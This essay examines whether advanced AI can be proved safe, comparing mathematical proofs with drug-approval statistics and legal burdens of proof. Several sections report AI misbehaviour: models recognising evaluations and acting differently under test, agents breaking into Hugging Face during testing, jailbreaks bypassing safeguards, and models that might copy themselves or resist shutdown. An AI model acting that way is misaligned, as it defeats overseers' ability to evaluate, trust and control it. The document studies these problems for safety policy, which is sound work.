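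Doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee further, and a footnote in the paper shows by how much. Suppose someone has proved that a system will meet its specification for *n* steps according to the world model, and that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step. The probability that the system will meet the specification in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone has to estimate ε from how well the model has predicted events so far, so even this guarantee depends partly on evidentiary proof.

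People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the system to be safe whichever they choose. If the range is too narrow, the guarantee fails when someone does something outside it. If it is very wide, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action.

The paper's legal demand is milder than the one in *Provably safe systems*. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would carry the burden of showing that a system is safe, with evidence "adequate to justify high confidence that the AI system is safe". That evidence could be theoretical, empirical or both. But the paper argues that tests alone won't be enough for the most capable systems. OpenAI, for example, spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. A developer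 would therefore need a mathematical model of the system's effects, but not necessarily a theorem that nothing can go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous system needs to predict the result of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. Their better answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can challenge them.

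### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of both proposals, and Omohundro replied in the discussion below it. Dickson's main objection was that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified its landing software, but the proof covered only faults inside the program. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

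Biology is even harder. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which they chose because it was simple. Dickson argued that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years.

He also argued that nobody can specify all the harm an AI system might do. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up. It isn't clear what a specification against misinformation would contain, or whose beliefs the world model would have to include.

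Omohundro replied that people can prove things about a system without simulating it. For instance, a physicist can prove that a weight on an ideal spring keeps the same total energy, which limits how far it will ever travel. He is right that a proof doesn't always need as much as Dickson asked for. But nobody has found a comparable shortcut for proving what viruses do to people, so he has shown only that one might exist.

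His more practical reply was that DNA machines should make only sequences that a responsible body had approved with a digital signature, rather than work out for themselves which sequences are harmful. They should also erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with them. Engineers could plausibly specify that, but a proof would then show that the machine makes only approved sequences. Whether those sequences are harmless would depend on the people who approve them and the evidence they use. This is also a retreat from *Provably safe systems*, in which AI would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans".

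Omohundro also gave the example of bridges, which engineers have reliable rules for building, and said a computer could prove that a design follows those rules. Another participant objected that the rules assume an engineer who wants the bridge to stand, so somebody who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build one that collapsed. This is a serious problem for Omohundro, who wants proofs mainly because powerful AI systems may be hostile.

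A similar example from software supports Dickson's point about specifying harm. People can in principle prove that attackers can't break into a particular program, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never damage somebody else's computer. The program might send harmless-looking requests that trigger a fault in a remote database, and the specification would have to rule this out even if nobody had discovered the fault yet.

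Dickson's objections succeed against a theorem that an AI system will never harm anyone, but they are much weaker against theorems about locks, chips and access to computers. Even for those, he asked how a buyer would know that their machine was the one described in the proof. Tamper detection helps after the machine leaves the factory, but somebody still has to inspect how it was made. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help find proofs, but he doubted that it would soon provide the models and specifications, so AI's later progress at proving theorems doesn't settle the dispute.

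### The British research programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government, has put money into this approach. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), a paper for the agency, suggested that scientific world models and mathematical proofs together "may be the answer" to getting the benefits of powerful AI without the harm. ARIA then funded Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to set an upper limit on the probability of harm, which did not have to be zero.

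In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research areas and moved Mathematics for Safe AI into one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. A note on the page for Dalrymple's paper says that its beliefs still hold, that its remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding. The reorganisation is therefore not good evidence that the approach has failed or succeeded. ARIA was paying researchers to find out whether such proofs are possible, which doesn't commit the government to requiring them from developers.

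### People who deny wanting a proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, but they don't demand a proof that it is safe. The website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also doubts that such proofs are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a proof probably wouldn't be worth producing even if it were possible, and that they approve of society taking justified risks.

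Yudkowsky and Soares oppose superintelligence because they expect disaster if anyone builds it with present knowledge. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, whose passengers should want to stop because of the cliff, even if the seat belts and airbags were perfect. Objecting that absolute safety is an unreasonable standard therefore doesn't answer their argument. A critic has to argue that the danger doesn't exist or is further off than they think.

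In effect, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts the burden of showing that the danger is great. Someone who thought disaster unlikely but possible would need a further reason to stop, such as a rule that developers lose when the question is unresolved. In this answer, the book neither relies on such a rule nor specifies what evidence, short of a proof, would make building a superintelligence a justified risk.

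In 2013 MIRI, where both men work, treated proof as necessary for safety but not sufficient. It wrote, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." But it also said that proofs give more confidence than people could otherwise have, never a 100% guarantee. Its staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because readers misunderstood them. ("Friendly" was MIRI's word for AI that is good for humanity.)

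Critics who thought that MIRI wanted proofs therefore had some basis for it, but they sometimes mistook what it wanted to prove. People had accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, and MIRI found that he had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. It thought he probably meant proofs about the system's internal structure, such as that the system would keep its goals when it rewrote its own code, rather than proofs about what it would do in the physical world. MIRI also didn't expect to verify a whole AGI system, and suggested that developers might verify only the top layer, which controls the rest.

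The 2013 statement is also a prediction about which projects will fail. That prediction can support a law against building AI without proofs, but justifying the law also requires an argument about which risks are worth taking. Yudkowsky and Soares now make that argument without mentioning proofs.

### Russell's theorems and Tegmark's number

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, titled a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* "Provably Beneficial AI". A 2017 theorem from his research group is an example of what he means. It concerns an AI system designed to benefit a person without full information about what would benefit them.

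Suppose an AI assistant could reorganise someone's files, with an even chance of saving them six hours or losing them four. If it goes ahead, the average gain is one hour. If it asks first, and the person agrees only when the change would help, the average gain is three hours. The assistant therefore has a reason to let the person stop it. Under the general theorem, asking never does worse than going ahead, provided that asking has no downside of its own and the person always judges correctly. In this example, if the person misjudges more than 40% of the time, the assistant does better by going ahead.

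The proof is mathematical, but it doesn't show that a particular product is safe, since the product's objectives may differ from those the theorem assumes and its users may judge badly. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, acknowledge that proofs of this kind may rest on assumptions about how people behave. They also discuss a tolerable-risk standard, in which society could limit how often harmful events of a given size may occur each year, ideally after collective deliberation. Developers would then have to show that their systems stay within that limit. So although Russell's best-known phrase contains the word "provably", he has endorsed a standard that allows some risk.

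Tegmark has asked for risk estimates as well as proofs. In 2025 he called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which he named the Compton constant after Arthur Compton, a physicist who had considered the chance that the first atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. A company could comply by reporting even a probability as alarming as 5%. Whether it may then proceed depends on the highest probability a regulator would accept and on how trustworthy the calculation is.

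| Who | Wording | Sense of "prove" |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | "never run versions that don't provably obey" the requirements | Mathematical proof, with a legal duty to supply it |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell | Evidence "adequate to justify high confidence" | Burden of proof on developers, who may meet it with evidence, mathematical proof or both |
| Russell, in his own book | "Provably Beneficial AI" | Mathematical proof about an idealised system and user |
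| Tegmark in 2025 | Companies should calculate the probability of losing control (paraphrase) | Evidentiary proof, once someone sets a threshold |
| MIRI in 2013 | "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work" | Mathematical proof as necessary but not sufficient |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | "We aren't demanding mathematical proof that things will go well" | None; they argue that disaster is the likely outcome |

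## What drug-style evidence establishes, and what it would take for AI

Drug approval, which Tegmark and Omohundro cited as the precedent for their rule, relies on evidence from testing. Several AI bills use the phrase "safe and effective", which comes from drug law.

### How a drug gets approved

Under U.S. law (*21 U.S.C. § 355*), a new drug stays off the market by default, because nobody may sell it across state lines without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company must submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The FDA can refuse a drug if tests show it is unsafe or if its safety remains unclear. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists "insufficient information about the drug" among the grounds for refusal.

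Companies gather the evidence in stages, starting with animal tests. In phase 1 they give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2 they treat up to several hundred patients and look for common side effects and signs of benefit. In phase 3 they test whether the drug works, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients.

A phase 3 trial normally needs a control group, since some patients would have recovered without the drug and others feel better because they expect to. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to an alternative, such as a placebo, and ideally nobody knows who got which until the end. If the two groups differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the drug is the likely cause.

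Congress requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, quotes the legal definition, which calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The definition leaves experts to judge how many patients a company must test and how large the benefit must be.

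Safety is a matter of judgement too. The FDA assumes that "all drugs have adverse effects", and considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when patients use it as the label directs. So it can approve a cancer drug that damages some patients' hearts but refuse a headache pill that does the same.

Approval has never meant that a drug is harmless. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published the next year, people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the result could mean that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen was protective. In 2004 a trial of about 2,600 patients compared Vioxx with a placebo. Each year, there were 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients on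 Vioxx, against 0.78 per 100 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug, which millions of people had taken by then.

### One trial or two?

The FDA long interpreted the law as requiring two successful trials. According to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*, Congress amended the law in 1997 so that one trial could be enough if the company also had "confirmatory evidence", such as trial results for a closely related disease. Approval based on one trial has since become common. Kaplan (2026), *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most frequent number of studies per approval fell to one in 2017.

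In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that the agency would by default require only one trial (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Both men left the agency that spring. The new acting head then told a member of Congress that two earlier articles by the pair had not set agency policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*.

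The FDA's draft guidance, published in June, describes the one-trial route in detail, but lawyers disagree about what it changes. The Mondaq article finds that it sets no new default, while *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, also from Mondaq, suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. One good trial with supporting evidence is often enough in practice, but the FDA has not adopted a firm rule.

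The number of trials matters because useless drugs sometimes do well by luck. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in each trial. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If one trial is enough, about 90 working drugs and 22 useless ones will pass, so about one in five that pass will be useless. If two are required, about 81 working drugs will pass and probably no more than one useless one. The FDA reasons in the same way and may set a stricter threshold for a drug that seemed unlikely to work.

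Makary and Prasad replied that repetition doesn't make up for bad design. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* quotes their warning that without a check on quality "two trials may even provide a false assurance". They are right about errors that trials share, such as a poorly chosen control group. For this reason, the draft guide treats two trials with different designs as potentially more persuasive than two identical ones. Similarly, an AI developer can't correct a flawed test by running it a million times.

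### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and it never fails. If each run has the same chance *p* of failure, and no run affects another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we look for the *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

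*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, passing every test would be less than 5% likely. This doesn't quite mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*, because the calculation ignores whatever else people know about the system.

The FDA relies on the same arithmetic. According to its guide *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), if 100 patients take a drug for a year without a serious reaction, there is reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no more than 3%. For long-term drugs against conditions that don't threaten life, the FDA expects companies to treat about 1,500 people in all. It doesn't expect trials to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. A reaction that affects one in 10,000 has about an 86% chance of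 not occurring at all among 1,500 patients.

AI developers can run far more tests than drug companies, but people also use AI products far more often than drugs. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day. The table assumes one billion uses.

| Clean, independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the record can't rule out |
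|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. A thousand failures a day would be embarrassing if they were rude answers and disastrous if they were usable recipes for nerve gas. Testing that turns up one failure is still useful evidence, but the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to reach a bound of one in a million.

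### Three billion hours

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in aviation. Regulators want a failure that could bring down an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not show that software was that reliable. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

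If we count hours instead of trials, the same calculation requires about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running day and night. If engineers fix a bug during the test, they strictly have to start again, because the repair may have introduced another.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of a further *s* hours without a failure after *t* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year without a failure therefore gives only even odds of another, and 99% confidence that the next year will be free of failures would take 99 years without one.

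Combining programs would get round this if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could establish independence without as much testing as before. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would, if independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. In experiments, however, programs written by separate teams had failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. The same objection applies to AI developers who use one model to monitor another, especially if they trained both on similar data.

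Airliners still fly safely with critical software. In addition to testing, engineers rely on careful development, redundant hardware and long experience with similar systems. The 1993 results concern what testing alone can establish, so they don't show that such software is unsafe.

### When tests don't resemble use

The 3/*n* rule assumes the tests are a fair sample of real use. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing what to type. Suppose one prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards. An ordinary user will almost never type such a prompt, but once somebody posts one online, it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

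The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. Developers often use an AI system to grade millions of answers, and the grader makes mistakes. If it detects only a fraction *d* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the number of trials required. Running more trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the grader never detects.

Test results are easier to treat as independent for drugs than for AI, since one patient's reaction rarely causes another's. OpenAI's agents traded messages during the Hugging Face breach, so counting each agent as a separate experiment would be wrong. A drug also stays the same for decades, while developers may update a model within weeks and then have to argue that the old results still apply.

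### Models that recognise a test

A drug works the same way in a trial as at home, but some machines behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. US officials said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

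In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of real use to measure how well the models could tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published evidence that recognising a test also changes how a model behaves. They had trained two OpenAI models to avoid "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness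 reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Later results made such tests harder to interpret. Anthropic reported at the end of that month that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo ran preliminary tests on an early version and found no egregious misconduct. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Both results leave out any cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

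Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only the other 10% are evidence about real use, so 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results can establish a bound.

Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor models in use and build tests from real conversations, which makes the tests harder for a model to detect. This works best for everyday requests. A developer can't let a model take over a real power station to see what it does next, and the model may detect that a simulated one is a test.

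### A randomised trial of AI help in biology

A drug-style trial can also test whether AI makes people more dangerous. The most thorough public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the safety filters switched off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged success didn't know who had used AI.

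The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore found no measurable difference from using AI, but it did not prove the models safe.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling more often than not.

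Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. The evidence suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

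To treat such a trial as evidence of safety, a regulator would have to decide beforehand how large an effect it could tolerate and require the whole interval to lie below that limit. Drug companies run similar trials to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. If the limit were a 1.5-fold increase, this trial would fail. If AI made no difference and about 6% of people succeeded either way, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect was below the limit. That is about twenty times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited.

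The results of even a trial that large would apply only to the people and models in it. Most participants were undergraduates, and trained biologists might gain either more or less from AI than they did. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared six months later.

### Learning after release

The best defence of the drug model is that it doesn't require complete knowledge of a drug's risks before release. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) acknowledges that even large trials can't identify every risk, and that some will appear only when many thousands or millions of people take the drug. Companies and doctors therefore keep reporting problems after approval. If new evidence means a drug is no longer shown to be safe, the FDA can withdraw approval under the law reproduced in the Social Security Administration's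 *P.L. 75–717* (1938).

The 3/*n* rule shows why a staged release works. If a developer has seen *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is at most 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the next stage allows ten times as many uses, the expected number of failures is at most 10*n* × 3/*n* = 30. This limit is the same whether the developer is moving from 1,000 uses to 10,000 or from a million to 10 million. A developer who stops as soon as failures appear can therefore expand to a billion uses without first running three billion tests.

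AI companies could monitor and withdraw their products better than drug companies in some respects. When a model runs on a developer's own computers, the developer can record what it does and switch it off within minutes, while recalled pills may stay in people's homes for years. But companies would still have to detect the harm. Heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to suspect Vioxx when a patient had one. If a chatbot made some users slightly more likely to harm themselves, individual reports might not reveal that either, and researchers would need a comparison group.

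This reply holds for many kinds of harm. Faulty code, bad medical advice and most frauds are serious, but each failure affects a limited number of people and the developer can learn from it. Demanding near-certainty before release would be excessive for such harms, as it would be for most medicines.

### When withdrawal comes too late

The same arithmetic is not enough to show that a model is safe when a single failure is intolerable. Thirty expected failures may be acceptable if each is a wrong answer about tax, but not if each could start a pandemic. Switching off a model would not stop the spread of a dangerous new virus it had helped someone release.

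The reply also depends on being able to withdraw a product. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and they can't recall the copies. A model also couldn't be withdrawn if it copied itself to other computers or prevented people from shutting it down. If a model behaved well only while it had little power, its good behaviour in the early stages would be weak evidence of how it would behave in later stages, when it had new opportunities.

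Some harms happen before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no product to withdraw. Drug law addresses this by generally requiring a company to get the FDA's permission before the first human trial as well as before the first sale. An equivalent for AI would have to cover testing and use inside the company.

The people at risk from AI may also differ from those at risk from a drug. The FDA accepts more uncertainty about drugs for deadly diseases, partly because many patients tell it they would rather have a promising drug early than wait for better evidence. Those patients could benefit from the drug themselves, but a pandemic that started with a chatbot's advice could kill people who had never used a chatbot.

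Testers can't estimate the risk of catastrophes like these by waiting for them to happen. To confirm from experience alone that the yearly chance is below one in a million, a regulator would need about three million years without a catastrophe. Testers can instead study the steps that would lead to one: whether a model can give the necessary help, whether it does so when asked, and whether other safeguards then fail. Hong and colleagues studied part of the first step. If each step has a 1% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. But a model capable enough to help with a weapon may also be better at getting past the safeguards, which would make the risk higher.

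## What a legal burden of proof decides

Tests can rarely settle whether an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe, so whoever decides whether to release it will usually have to do so without being certain. Courts and regulators routinely make decisions under uncertainty, and they do it using a burden of production, a burden of persuasion and a standard of proof.

### Two burdens and a standard

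The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a court to consider the question. Suppose a customer falls in a supermarket and sues, claiming that the staff left the floor wet. If she offers no evidence that the floor was wet, the judge can end the case without hearing from the supermarket.

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Suppose the customer testifies that the floor was wet and an employee testifies that it was dry. The jury has to consider her claim because she has produced evidence. But if the jurors find the two accounts equally likely, she loses because she has the burden of persuasion.

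The standard of proof is how strongly the party with the burden of proof must persuade the judge or jury. In most civil cases it is "more likely than not", and in criminal cases it is "beyond reasonable doubt". Jurors who think it 80% likely that a man hit his neighbour should find him liable if the neighbour sues, but acquit him if the state prosecutes.

A law that gave AI developers "the burden of proof" could mean either a burden of production or a burden of persuasion. If developers had only the burden of production, they would have to submit test results, and officials would then have to show that the model was dangerous. If developers had the burden of persuasion, officials could refuse a model just because the results did not convince them that it was safe.

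### Presumptions

Under a presumption, a court accepts one fact once somebody has proved another. If a sender proves that she posted a correctly addressed letter, the court presumes that it arrived. In US federal civil cases, under *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* in the U.S. Code, the recipient then has to produce evidence that it didn't, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. If that was the sender, and the recipient swears that no letter came, the sender still has to persuade the court that it arrived. Under a rival approach, the recipient would have to persuade the court that it didn't.

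A law that presumed advanced AI to be unsafe would be mild under the federal approach, because a developer could rebut the presumption with credible test results, and the government would then have to prove the AI dangerous. The same law would be much stricter under the rival approach.

The legal text *Criminal Presumptions* explains that the presumption of innocence is a traditional way of stating that the prosecution carries the burden of persuasion. It isn't the kind of presumption that takes effect only once someone has proved some other fact. "Unsafe until proven safe" likewise specifies only who has to do the persuading.

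### When the burden changes the result

If the evidence is overwhelming, it doesn't matter who carries the burden. How much doubt is needed before it matters depends on the standard.

Suppose a regulator has seen all the evidence and thinks a model has a 70% chance of being safe enough. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the model is safe enough, the regulator must refuse the release. If the state has to show with 95% confidence that the model is not safe enough, the release goes ahead, because the regulator sees only a 30% chance that it isn't. The two rules give opposite results whenever the probability of safety is between 5% and 95%. Under a "more likely than not" standard, they differ only when the chances are exactly even. People who want a high standard therefore have the most reason to care who carries the burden.

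The applicant usually carries the burden of proof in licensing, while the state carries it in enforcement. US nuclear law uses both arrangements. *Burden of proof*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order", unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. A company that wants to run a reactor has to justify the licence, and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have to justify any penalty they later seek against it.

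Licensing and enforcement also differ in whether the activity can go on before a decision. An unlicensed reactor stays off until the applicant wins, whereas an activity facing enforcement normally continues until the state wins. The state may also have to get much of its evidence from the company it is pursuing. Drug approval works like licensing. Some of the US federal AI bills of 2026 follow the licensing model, and others follow the enforcement model.

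### Reasonable assurance and reasonable certainty

Regulators often use standards between "more likely than not" and certainty. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants a reactor licence, it considers whether the applicant's plans give "reasonable assurance" of compliance with its regulations, according to *Common standards* in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to a digest of its past decisions, the Commission must be persuaded that the plant will not endanger public health and safety.

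In 1976 a federal court interpreted "reasonable assurance" in a dispute over a geological fault at a reactor site. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), the court ruled that the phrase did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the regulations would have stated that standard if it applied. The court declined to decide whether the evidence had to weigh clearly in favour of safety, since a study of the site met that test anyway. In a 2009 case the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to equate the phrase with 95% confidence or any other percentage.

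A phrase as loose as "reasonable assurance" can work for reactors because many precise rules support it. Regulators also have numerical goals. According to *Affirmative safety*, a reactor design must be shown to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. At that limit, 100 reactors would average one damaged core a century. Officials who had to find "reasonable assurance" about an AI model would have no comparable rules to rely on.

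Under US pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" before it sets a tolerance, the legal limit on how much of a pesticide may remain in food. The EPA considers how toxic the pesticide and its breakdown products are, how much farmers apply and how often, how much remains when the food reaches the market, and every other way people are exposed, such as drinking water.

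The EPA turns the phrase into numbers by using safety margins. It typically takes a dose that caused no observed harm in animals, divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and divides by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. It may divide by another 10 to protect children. With all three divisions, a dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in animals becomes a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day for people. The margin makes sense because harm generally increases with the dose. Nobody has a similar scale for AI models, so it is unclear what a tenfold margin for a model would be.

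"No harm" here doesn't mean zero risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* contrasts the standard, which Congress adopted in 1996, with the "zero-risk" rule it kept for other food additives. That rule, the Delaney Clause, prohibits additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk.

### Where the standard should sit

Suppose an official has to allow or refuse the release of an AI system. Let *p* be the probability that it is safe, *B* the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Refusal counts as zero. On average, release is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worthwhile when

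*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, and therefore

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

| Harm if unsafe, compared with benefit if safe | Probability of safety needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 9,999 times as large | 99.99% |

The same reasoning explains why criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. When a customer sues a supermarket, a wrong verdict for the customer is about as bad as a wrong verdict for the supermarket, so the threshold is 50%.

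As *H* grows without limit, the threshold approaches certainty. This is why people who fear extinction can sound as if they want a theorem. They may think extinction would be so great a harm that no realistic series of tests could justify the risk. But a theorem might not be enough either, because *p* also depends on the chance that the theorem rests on a wrong model, assumption or specification.

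### Three objections to the formula

Refusing a release also carries risk, which the formula leaves out. In a letter against a California AI bill, CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, and its allies argued that the bill would hamper AI that could protect people from dangerous models built elsewhere. If refusing a release does harm *R* on average, the threshold falls to (*H* − *R*)/(*H* + *B*). With *H* at 99, *B* at 1 and *R* at 20, for example, the required probability of safety falls from 99% to 79%.

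This matters most for arguments from extinction. If *R* stays fixed while *H* grows, the threshold approaches certainty. But if refusal also exposes humanity to disaster, perhaps because AI would have prevented a pandemic, *R* may grow along with *H*. If *R* were always half of *H*, the threshold would never exceed 50%, however large the harm. So people who want near-certainty before release have to argue both that extinction would be terrible and that refusal is much safer than release.

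A second objection is that rivals may proceed anyway. Suppose a company has a system that, if unsafe, would cause harm 99 times as large as its benefit. There is also a 90% chance that a rival will release an equivalent system and cause the same harm. If the company holds back, it prevents only a tenth of the expected harm but gives up all of its profit. If we count that profit as *B*, the company's threshold falls from 99% to about 91%.

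For the public, though, the rival's system would bring most of the same benefit as well as most of the same harm. Holding back would prevent a tenth of the harm and give up a tenth of the benefit, so the threshold is still 99%, although the stakes are lower. The objection is therefore better as an explanation of why companies race than as a reason for a government to let them. A licensing law would also bind domestic rivals, so the objection would apply only to foreign ones.

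The hardest objection to answer is that people disagree about *p*. *Affirmative safety* cites a 2023 estimate by Amodei that AI had a 10–25% chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If the same figures applied to a single release, the release would be worthwhile only if the harm were less than nine times the benefit at 10%, or three times at 25%. Someone who used the formula just as correctly but put the chance at one in a million would accept the release even if the harm were several hundred thousand times the benefit.

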